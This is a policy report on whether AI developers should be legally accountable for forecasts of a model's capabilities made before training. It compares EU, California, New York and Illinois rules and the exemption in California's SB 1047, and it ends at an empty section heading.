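# Holding AI developers legally accountable for capability forecasts made before training

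## What a capability forecast is and why a law might depend on one

A capability forecast is a statement, made before an AI developer trains a new model, of what that model will be able to do, ideally with probabilities. Lawmakers have taken an interest in these forecasts because some duties, such as guarding a model against theft, work best if they start before or during training, when no one can yet test the finished model. If a law imposes those duties only on dangerous models, someone must judge in advance which models will be dangerous. That is usually the developer, who also pays for the precautions. The legal questions are whether a developer should pay when its forecast turns out too low, how much it should pay, and how anyone could tell whether it lied or was unlucky.

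### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. Before training one, engineers choose its size, data and amount of computing, and test ideas on small models. This work costs more than outsiders tend to assume. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs for released models took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, or about $500 million of $5 billion. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12% and 23%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. Although not all of this spending served a single product, a developer about to start a large training run has already paid for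 considerable evidence about how the run will go, and outsiders have seen little of it.

The developer then starts the training run, the computation that produces the model. In the first and usually largest stage, pre-training, the model typically predicts what comes next in a very large body of text and other material, while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who survey the science for governments in the *International AI Safety Report*, report that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a "base model". In post-training, developers refine it with selected examples and rewards for good answers, testing it between rounds until it does what they want.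 They then connect it to tools and filters, release it, and monitor how people use it.

The standard measure of a training run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its full rated speed (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy ten thousand such chips for about a year.

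Developers cannot measure a model's abilities before training starts. They do test "snapshots", copies of the model saved partway through training, but by then they are already spending money on the run. Some of the most informative tests are also slow because they need people. In an uplift trial, for example, volunteers attempt a task using the model, and testers judge how much it helped.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes early signs during training that the model would have very strong general abilities. These signs worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before opening an early version to wide use by its own staff on 24 February. Testing showed a leap in hacking ability. Without human guidance, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 7 April Anthropic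 published the card and explained that it would give the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. This decision about release came too late to affect how the company had guarded the model during training, or whether to train it at all.

### The timing problem

A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as a defined degree of help with a cyberattack, at which extra legal duties begin. If the only duty is to keep a dangerous model off the market, the developer can train the model, test it and then decide whether to release it. Other duties have to begin before the finished model is tested. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that a thief can copy a model before its release, and a stolen copy is hard to recover. The paper also suggests testing more often during training and letting a run start only once certain safety and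 security milestones are met. A developer has to know about such duties when it plans the run, months before it has test results from the finished model.

Anderljung and colleagues argue that if regulation covers development as well as release, it should be possible to determine whether the rules apply to a model before anyone builds it. But in the same appendix they concede that, as of 2023, there was no rigorous method for reliably predicting whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities.

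A law can instead use a proxy for capability, and training compute is the most popular one. Heim and Koessler list its advantages. A developer can estimate it from the plan before training starts, and has its own financial reasons to get the estimate right. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Using less compute generally produces a weaker model, which limits the scope for cheating. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reporting above 10²⁶ FLOP.

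Compute, however, measures danger only indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's error in predicting its training data, lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to go with greater risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise, and the imprecision accumulates. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, so a fixed compute threshold covers a shrinking share of the models it was meant to cover. Post-training further weakens the relationship between training compute and ability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, and Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains come increasingly from post-training.

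For these reasons Heim and Koessler would use compute only to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and would let capability tests decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. That is sensible for safeguards at release, but it can't settle which safeguards are needed during training, because the tests have not happened yet. For that period they would require precautions for every run above the compute threshold, which the developer may drop later if they prove unnecessary. Developers of harmless models would therefore bear the burden of these precautions too.

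Anderljung and colleagues discuss another stand-in, which is to compare the planned model with the best existing model that testers have found to be safe. A planned model that looks weaker than the safe one is exempt from the rules. This comparison relies on an objective proxy, meaning a measurable past fact used in place of a forecast. But a model that looks weaker because it uses less data and compute may have a better algorithm, so someone must still forecast whether that difference matters.

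A capability forecast estimates what matters most here, which is what the model will be able to do. It can account for the new algorithm, the planned post-training and the results of small-scale experiments, all of which a compute figure leaves out. But it is also a matter of opinion, and the person best placed to form that opinion has a financial stake in it. Heim and Koessler also judged in 2024 that such forecasts were probably still highly unreliable.

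### Three forms of forecast

The simplest forecast is a yes or no answer to whether the model will cross the threshold. It is easy to check afterwards, but it leaves out how sure the forecaster was. A developer that puts the chance of crossing at 40% and one that puts it at 1% can both answer "no" in good faith, since both think "no" is more likely. A legislator who wants to distinguish between these two developers needs another form of forecast.

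A forecast of a level predicts where a model will fall on a scale, such as a score on a named test or a series of capability thresholds. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the upper one, CB-2, if it can significantly help expert-backed teams with new weapons whose damage could go far beyond that of COVID-19. A developer might forecast that its next model will reach CB-1 but not CB-2. The advantage over a yes-or-no forecast is that a wrong forecast can be judged by how far off it was. A forecast that is two thresholds too low is worse than one that is one too low, and the error in a forecast test score can be expressed as a number.

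A probability forecast gives the chance, such as 5% or 40%, that a model will cross the capability threshold. It is the most informative of the three kinds of forecast, but also the hardest to hold a forecaster accountable for, because no single result can contradict it unless the forecast was 0% or 100%. A legislature that wants the forecast to determine whether a duty applies must also choose a trigger, such as 20%, and developers would then want their forecasts to stay below it.

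All three depend on resolution criteria, rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to testing AI models, recommends defining capability thresholds clearly while designing the tests and not debating them once testing has begun. Clear thresholds are hard to write. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had passed CB-1, even with the finished model available to test. The company concluded that the model had not passed CB-2, but acknowledged that it, like many other models, already qualified on a very literal reading of "significantly help." Anthropic expects to reword its policy. If a statute had used the same words, the truth of a developer's honest "no" would have depended on how a court read "significantly."

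### The example run

In a hypothetical training run, called the example run from here on, compute costs $500 million. This is close to the $490 million that the research group Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. The law in this example sets a capability threshold and requires the developer to declare, before training, the probability that the model will cross it. If the declared probability is 20% or more, the developer must pay $30 million for early safeguards and testing. The developer privately believes the probability is 40%.

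Unless developers face consequences when their forecasts prove too low, this developer gains by declaring 19%. It saves $30 million immediately, while any harm the safeguards would have prevented is uncertain, would come later and would fall largely on other people. Shading means reporting a forecast lower than one's real belief in order to gain by it.

### Dishonest, careless and unlucky misses

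Suppose the developer declares 10%, skips the safeguards, and later testing finds the model over the threshold. The gap between declared capability (what the developer forecast) and realised capability (what testing finds) is a miss. A forecast can overstate or understate capability, but understatements are the ones that matter here, so "miss" means an understatement unless otherwise stated.

If a developer declares a 10% chance that a model will have a certain capability, and tests later show that it does, there are three possible explanations. The developer may have believed the chance was 40% and written 10%, which is dishonest. It may have believed 10% only because nobody ran the usual small-scale experiments, or nobody read the results, which is careless. Or it may have done the work properly, and the one-in-ten case came up. Legal systems commonly punish deceit, make people pay for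 negligence, and leave bad luck alone, but the declared figure and the test result are the same in all three cases.

Suppose developers declare a 10% chance of crossing the threshold for each of 100 runs like the example run. In 90 of them, the developer believes that figure and is right about the odds. In the other ten, the developer correctly believes the chance is 40% but has shaded the forecast down to 10%. On average, nine of the honest runs and four of the shaded ones will cross the threshold, so nine of the 13 misses will be innocent. A regulator that fined every miss would mostly be fining honest developers, while one that fined none would leave shading unpunished. To do better, it has to examine evidence of what the developer knew at the time, such as dated test results, internal estimates and emails.

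Even with those records, it can be hard to tell a careless forecast from an unlucky one. According to the news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and the model's hacking skills grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Anthropic also found that the model's overall gains exceeded its earlier trend. A forecaster who searched the training plan for security work, or who extended the trend, would have honestly underestimated the model. A critic could argue that this forecaster was still careless, because a competent one would have expected a model that got much better at writing software to get better at breaking it too.

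### Five views on what to do

Some would require a senior officer to certify the developer's forecast and would hold the company accountable if it proves wrong. Others would publish the forecasts and score them once test results are in, relying mainly on developers' concern for their reputations. A third group would have the regulator make the forecast instead of the developer. Supporters of safe harbors would protect any developer that followed a set procedure from penalty, even if the result was bad. Sceptics would attach legal duties to things that can be measured, such as training compute or the test results of existing models, rather than to forecasts.

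## What developers must already forecast under European and American law

Existing law mostly requires AI developers to forecast how much compute they will use, and seldom what the resulting model will be able to do. In the European Union, a developer must estimate training compute before a large run. It may also submit a capability forecast to avoid the strictest duties. If it has signed a voluntary code, it must estimate when one of its models will next reach a more dangerous level of ability. California, New York and Illinois regulate many of the same companies but do not require capability forecasts before training. None of these laws fines a developer merely because an honest and careful forecast turned out wrong.

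### Notifying the European Commission

The EU AI Act requires developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to test it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Under Article 52, they must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it.

Developers must forecast their computing use because the two-week notice period can begin when they learn in advance that a model will cross the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers allocate computing resources before the main pre-training run, so they should estimate the total computation before that run begins. An estimate above the threshold starts the notice period. Otherwise, the developer must keep tracking its actual and expected computing use, because later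 training counts towards the total. The notice gives the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explains how the developer calculated it. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

This forecast is easy to make because the developer decides how much compute to use. If the figure turns out wrong, the usual reason will be a change of plan. A developer cannot avoid the notice by predicting a weak model. The $500 million example run would be far above 10²⁵ FLOP, so its developer would have to notify the Commission whether it put the chance of dangerous capability at 40% or at 1%.

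### Using a forecast to escape the duties

Under European law, developers can use capability forecasts to seek an exception. A developer that notifies the Commission may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. It would naturally argue that the model will lack "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. As evidence, the Commission wants whatever the developer knows about the model's achieved or expected abilities, including forecast benchmark results. These might come from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the model's architecture, data, training techniques and expected use of tools. These details would help its staff judge whether the forecast is plausible.

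The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission will take into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Planned safeguards do not count as an argument, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. The developer's duties continue until the Commission tells the developer that it has accepted the argument.

A low enough forecast, if the Commission accepts it, can therefore remove duties that would otherwise apply during training. None of the American statutes gives a capability forecast that much legal effect. The developer must notify the Commission again if the underlying facts change substantially, or if the Commission's decision turns out to have rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. An honest forecasting error would probably meet one of these conditions. The Commission may then reverse its decision without proof that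 the developer lied, but by then a thief may already have copied the model while its developer was exempt.

The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones to decide whether it has "high-impact capabilities", and expects the required level to rise as those models improve. A developer could therefore win an exemption by correctly forecasting that its model would trail its rivals, even if the model crosses a fixed capability threshold such as Anthropic's CB-1.

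### Estimating when the next risk tier will arrive

The leading developers cannot plausibly claim to trail the frontier, so the more relevant forecast for them comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. This voluntary code, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

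*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires each signatory to write a framework that defines systemic risk tiers. These tiers are measurable levels of capability that call for set safeguards, and at least one must be above the level the developer's model has reached. For each risk with such tiers, Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the safety chapter also requires the developer to estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts pooled with other developers. The developer must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

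This is a forecast of a date, but it can sometimes be converted into a forecast about a particular model. If a developer gives a 40% chance of exceeding its highest tier by June, and only the example run could produce such a model by then, it has in effect given a 40% forecast for that run. If three models are due by June, nobody can tell how the 40% divides among them. A bare range such as "12 to 24 months" is even less informative, because it does not include how likely the developer thinks an earlier or later date is.

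The developer must complete its framework within four weeks of its Article 52 notice. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Because the notice is due within two weeks of the developer learning that it will cross the compute threshold, the estimate should reach the AI Office within about seven weeks of that point. In a run that lasts months, the model will probably still be in training.

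The code also requires a signatory to consider the capabilities it expects its models to have, as well as those they have now, when it decides which attackers its security must withstand. A low forecast could therefore justify weak security for a run that goes on to produce a dangerous model. A signatory must also take precautions before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, and an early date in its own framework would be good evidence that it did foresee them. Both rules give a developer some reason to forecast a later date.

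The code makes allowance for estimates that prove wrong. Under recital (d), the AI Office will treat information about future developments and business activities as subject to change. Such a provision is hard to avoid, since a developer that delays a run by six months for lack of chips will miss its estimated date without having misjudged the model. On a natural reading, though, the recital does not protect a developer that never believed its own estimate.

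Signatories must keep their frameworks up to date and record how and why they changed them, but no one has to compare the old estimates with what happened. The closest provision concerns safety margins, the extra caution a developer builds into its decisions about acceptable risk. These margins must account for possible weaknesses in the developer's assessments, and the code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. On that basis, a signatory that kept underestimating its models would have to use larger safety margins.

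### What the public can see

Outsiders cannot check most of these estimates. Signatories need to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and may remove commercially sensitive information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is both such a summary and the framework that California requires. It defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. A model can reach the third cyber tier by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. But the document contains no date, range or probability for reaching any tier, and does not identify the tier that OpenAI's current models have reached. OpenAI may have given those estimates to the AI Office, and the code allows it to omit them from the public summary.

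A joint forecast could reveal more without exposing any one company's plans. In March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office and the signatories discuss how to carry out the code, considered anonymised industry forecasts that would appear twice a year. There is little sign that it followed up. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the July meeting dealt with monitoring how people use models, copyright, and clauses that let a developer respond to less careful competitors. A joint forecast would still be useful to governments. Anonymity would give each developer less reason to skew its contribution, but it would also prevent anyone from holding the developer to it.

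### European fines

The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and requires the Commission to find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The clearest case for a fine is a developer that failed to give the Commission a required notification. Article 101 also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information under Article 91.

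Whether a misleading forecast can lead to a fine depends on where the developer made it. If the Commission formally requests a developer's internal capability estimates and the developer supplies figures it does not believe, Article 101 plainly applies. It is less clear whether Article 101 covers a slanted forecast in an argument for exemption, because the developer volunteered it. The Commission would have to show that the article extends to information it never formally requested, or that the developer broke some other part of the Act.

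The Commission would find it harder to penalize a developer for a bad estimate in a framework, because the code is voluntary and breaking it does not in itself breach the Act. It would probably have to link the estimate to a breach of the developer's legal duty to assess and reduce risk. Alternatively, it could request the supporting documents and penalize the developer if its answer is false.

### California's ban on misleading statements

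California uses compute and revenue to decide which companies to regulate. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model for which it has used, or "intends to use", that much compute, so its status can depend on its plans. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, an objective proxy for size.

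Future changes are likely to follow the same pattern. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training if the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A trigger based on the developer's own capability forecast would be hard for outsiders to verify.

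Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds and assesses models against them. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. None of this requires a forecast before training. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, in which the state trusts companies to disclose what they know and public bodies verify it. But the law will produce little evidence about how well developers can forecast capability.

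SB 53 can still apply to a forecast that a developer chooses to make. It bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The ban would probably apply to a public assurance that the next model will not be able to give such help.

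The ban does not apply to a statement "made in good faith" that was also "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose the developer of the example run publishes a forecast of 10% and the model crosses the threshold. If the developer believed 40%, it did not act in good faith. If it believed 10% because nobody had read the results of its small-scale experiments, it acted in good faith but probably not reasonably, so the exception would not protect it. If it believed 10% after a proper analysis, the exception applies. It may not even need the exception, since a 10% forecast is not false just because the unlikely outcome occurred.

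Industry opposition shaped these terms. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), legislators added the good-faith exception to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The ban also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

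Proving that a forecast was dishonest would require evidence from inside the company. SB 53 makes that evidence somewhat easier for the state to get, because it protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. These employees are likely to include the people who know what a developer really expected of a model.

SB 53 also penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If a developer's framework promised capability forecasts before each training run, the developer would have to make them, but they would not have to come true. This gives developers a reason to leave such a promise out. Frameworks have tended to be vague anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk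 management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" for important actions. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53.

### New York and Illinois

Two other states, including New York, have largely copied California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and a March 2026 amendment brought it into line with SB 53, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The two statutes share largely identical scope and core requirements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The remaining differences include New York's exemption for universities engaged in research and its restriction to models developed or operated at least partly in the state. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

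Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later. The state Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's ban on false or misleading statements and its good-faith exception almost word for word. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

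Under a new requirement, each large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that contains the false-statement ban, and may see unredacted copies of published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. An auditor could therefore compare a published forecast with the developer's internal estimates from the same week, which is the evidence needed to tell a deliberately skewed forecast from an honest one that proved wrong. However, the section does not single out forecasts, so an auditor might not think to compare them with internal estimates.

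### Which errors each law punishes

An honest and careful forecaster escapes a fine everywhere, but the rules for careless and dishonest forecasts vary.

| Rule | What the developer forecasts | Honest and careful, but wrong | Careless | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 52 notice | Training compute | No fine | Fine possible if it fails to notify | Fine possible if it fails to notify |
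| EU, argument for exemption | Capabilities, including test scores | No fine, but the exemption can end | Exemption can end; fine uncertain | Exemption can end; fine uncertain |
| EU Code, Measure 1.1(2)(c) | Date of exceeding the highest tier so far | No fine | Fine only through another provision of the Act | Fine only through another provision of the Act |
| California, SB 53 | Nothing required; the ban covers voluntary statements | No fine | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
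| New York, RAISE Act | Nothing required | Probably as in California | Probably punishable | Probably punishable |
| Illinois | Nothing required; the ban covers voluntary statements | No fine | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

European fines can be much larger than California's. The developer of the example run saves $30 million by shading its forecast. If California's penalty applied to that forecast, and the attorney general were certain to win, a single $1 million fine would take back one-thirtieth of the gain. A European fine on a developer with an annual turnover of $10 billion could reach $300 million. No American state requires a capability forecast, so a developer there can avoid the risk of being fined for a bad forecast by not publishing one.

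## The case for binding developers to a certified forecast

A legislature could require a developer to certify its forecast before training, and penalise the company if the forecast was dishonest or careless. The case for doing so is that the developer has the best evidence about a planned model and the most to gain from skewing its forecast. A regulator could try to rebuild that evidence itself, but holding the developer accountable for its forecast is cheaper.

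Certification might also lead companies to make better forecasts in the first place. An officer who has to sign a forecast has a reason to ask whether anyone ran the usual small-scale experiments and what the results were. The signed statement also records what the company claimed to believe and why, which investigators will need if the company later blames a wrong forecast on bad luck.

Certification is easier to defend if the legislature makes it optional. A developer that is unsure about its model can then take the precautions and certify nothing. Only a developer that wants to skip the precautions has to certify a forecast and be accountable for it, much as a taxpayer is accountable for a deduction they claim.

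### SB 1047's limited duty exemption

The fullest attempt to write this into law was California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The 5 June 2024 version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that named specific tests. The developer had to send the protocol to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

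To qualify for the limited duty exemption from these duties, a developer had to have "reasonable assurance" that the model would neither have a hazardous capability nor come close to having one. A hazardous capability was one that made certain harms significantly easier to cause, including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modifications, such as further training or access to new tools. It therefore had to forecast what the model could do after other people modified it, as well as what the model could do when training ended.

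The bill set out one way to qualify for an exemption before training. The planned model had to be no more capable in general than a reference model, which could be either a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or one that already had an exemption. A developer at the frontier would rarely find a suitable reference. Without one, it would have to take the precautions, train the model and test it, and could claim an exemption afterwards if the tests found nothing hazardous. Developers of weaker models could then use that model as their reference. If the example run was meant to beat every existing model, its developer could not have used the comparison, even if it sincerely believed the danger was small.

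Predicting that a model will be no stronger than a known one is easier than predicting its abilities from scratch, but it is still a forecast. The bill left unclear what would happen to the developers of weaker models if their reference model lost its exemption.

A developer that relied on the comparison had to send the Division a certificate, under penalty of perjury, stating the basis for its conclusion. The bill did not specify who had to sign this certificate, although it required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign the yearly certificate of compliance for models without an exemption. Making executives personally accountable for forecasts would require extending that rule to the first certificate.

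### What happened if the forecast was wrong

The bill treated a developer that made a "good faith error" as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties it had skipped. The developer would pay for the safeguards late and lose some weeks of use, but it would owe no penalty, even if the error came from carelessness.

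A developer might not discover its error within thirty days, because tests such as uplift trials are slow. A dishonest developer could also exploit the rule by certifying that its model will be weak, waiting for the results, and calling any miss an error. Suppose the $30 million in the example run is the cost of the bill's precautions. The model has a 60% chance of staying below the threshold, in which case the developer never pays. Otherwise it pays late. Unless the state could prove bad faith, understating the forecast would save the developer $18 million on average, minus the cost of any delay, and the model would be trained without the safeguards.

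When a developer did not report an error in time, the bill treated its exemption as unreasonable if the developer had reached the wrong answer by ignoring a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A risk counted as foreseeable if, by the time the developer released its model, another developer of a comparable model had already identified it. A finding by the Division, the federal standards institute NIST, or a testing organisation that either of them cited also counted.

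The advantage of this test is that a court can apply it without working out what the developer was thinking. After Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview in April 2026, for example, no developer of a comparable model could have argued that nobody knew strong coding skills could turn into dangerous hacking skills. But the cut-off date suits a decision about release better than a forecast. A developer that made its forecast in January and released the model in October would have to answer for risks that others identified in September. Read literally, the test even included risks that a rival had found but never published.

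An unreasonable exemption did not relieve the developer of its duties, so the developer would have been breaking the law since before training began. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the market price of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For the example run, the limits are $50 million and $150 million. Both exceed the $30 million the developer saves, but whether the penalties would deter the developer depends on its chance of being caught. Earlier drafts based the percentage on all non-labour development costs, which could have been much higher.

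### The earlier "positive safety determination"

The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required every developer of a covered model to assess before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. The June version softened this by making the assessment optional and replacing the standard with reasonable assurance, specifying that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

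The April comparison was stricter too. The planned model had to score lower than the reference model on all relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. Benchmark scores let others check the forecast, although one lucky test result could have disqualified a harmless model, and a developer could have held scores down on purpose. The June version dropped the benchmark requirement and kept only "general capability", which has no agreed measure. The Division had until July 2026 to issue guidance on thresholds and benchmarks, and before then a developer might not have known exactly what it was certifying.

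Even the scope of the bill's April version depended partly on a forecast. It covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Wiener later removed this clause and added the $100 million cost requirement, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Companies could then work out from their computing plans alone whether the bill applied to them.

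### Objections and replies

The perjury penalty drew some of the loudest complaints. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, the policy analyst Ball (2024) objected that developers would have to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capability, which he thought very hard to do for a general-purpose tool. The start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail just for failing to foresee misuse.

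Supporters replied that perjury requires a lie. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that a California prosecutor must show that the defendant knew the statement was false, and quotes Wiener's assurance that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury." That is a good answer for honest developers, but it also shows how little the threat could achieve. Prosecutors rarely charge perjury, because intent is hard to prove, and a merely careless forecaster has nothing to fear from it. Some critics still worried that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision, but a cautious company could avoid that risk by declining the exemption and taking the precautions.

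Other critics objected that developers could not prove the absence of danger. Researchers at Caltech called it "virtually impossible" to establish that no use of a model could cause catastrophe. Brookings agrees, but notes that the bill required only reasonable assurance. The California Chamber of Commerce sharpened the argument, saying that the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" because they had to train a model to learn whether it was hazardous, but could not train it until they had ruled that out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the Chamber at length in its analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

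This objection misread the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had already explained that a developer only had to determine whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities. The committee expected that most developers could not. Those developers would then take the precautions and go ahead with training. The objection has a fair point about the few developers that claimed an exemption, because they would be vouching for a model that did not yet exist, including whatever others might add to it later.

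The comparison rule also favoured followers over leaders. The first company to reach a given level of ability would pay for precautions and testing, and if its model proved harmless, rivals could use the result to skip both. The blogger Zvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, considered this a sensible feature, because a developer whose model was less capable than one already shown to be harmless only had to point that out. The leader is entering unknown territory, so it makes sense for it to take the most care. The followers' advantage would also disappear once leading models became dangerous, because a developer whose model fell between the strongest harmless model and the weakest dangerous one would have had no reference to rely on. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made the opposite complaint about the bill as a whole, that it would entrench the largest incumbents.

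Some critics thought the bill required too little. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argued that frontier developers should be strictly liable for the harm their models cause, even if they had been careful. A court would then not need to judge the forecast. But a developer would pay only after the harm had happened, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth.

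### Why legislators removed the exemption

On 18 June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection voted 8–0 to amend the bill, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, and the new text appeared two days later without the exemption. The committee gave two reasons for removing it. It said that asking developers to assess a model "before it exists" was confusing, and it endorsed the catch-22 objection that the Senate committee had answered eleven weeks earlier. It also argued that exempting some models above the compute threshold made little sense because the bill treated all of them as inherently risky. Under the amended bill, every developer of a covered model would have to set up a safety programme before training and assess the model's risks before using or releasing it.

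The second reason is better than the first, but it doesn't fit well with the rest of the analysis. The committee conceded that models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP might turn out to be completely harmless. Its solution was to let the Division change the compute threshold starting in 2027. That would have replaced many private forecasts with one public judgement about compute.

Some of the bill's supporters complained that removing the exemption raised costs without making anyone safer, because developers well behind the frontier would now take precautions for models that nobody expected to be dangerous. Whether they were right depends on how often exempt models would have turned out to be dangerous. Suppose precautions cost $30 million per run. If 1% of exempt models would have crossed the threshold, taking precautions for all of them would cost $3 billion per dangerous model. At 10%, the figure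 is $300 million, which is easier to justify for a model that could help cause mass casualties. The precautions might also have cost less. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* estimates that safety testing would probably add less than 1% to the cost of training a leading model. That would be under $5 million for the example run, though the estimate excludes the cost of security.

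Legislators later replaced the perjury threat with civil liability for lying to the government, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

### Making developers defend their assumptions

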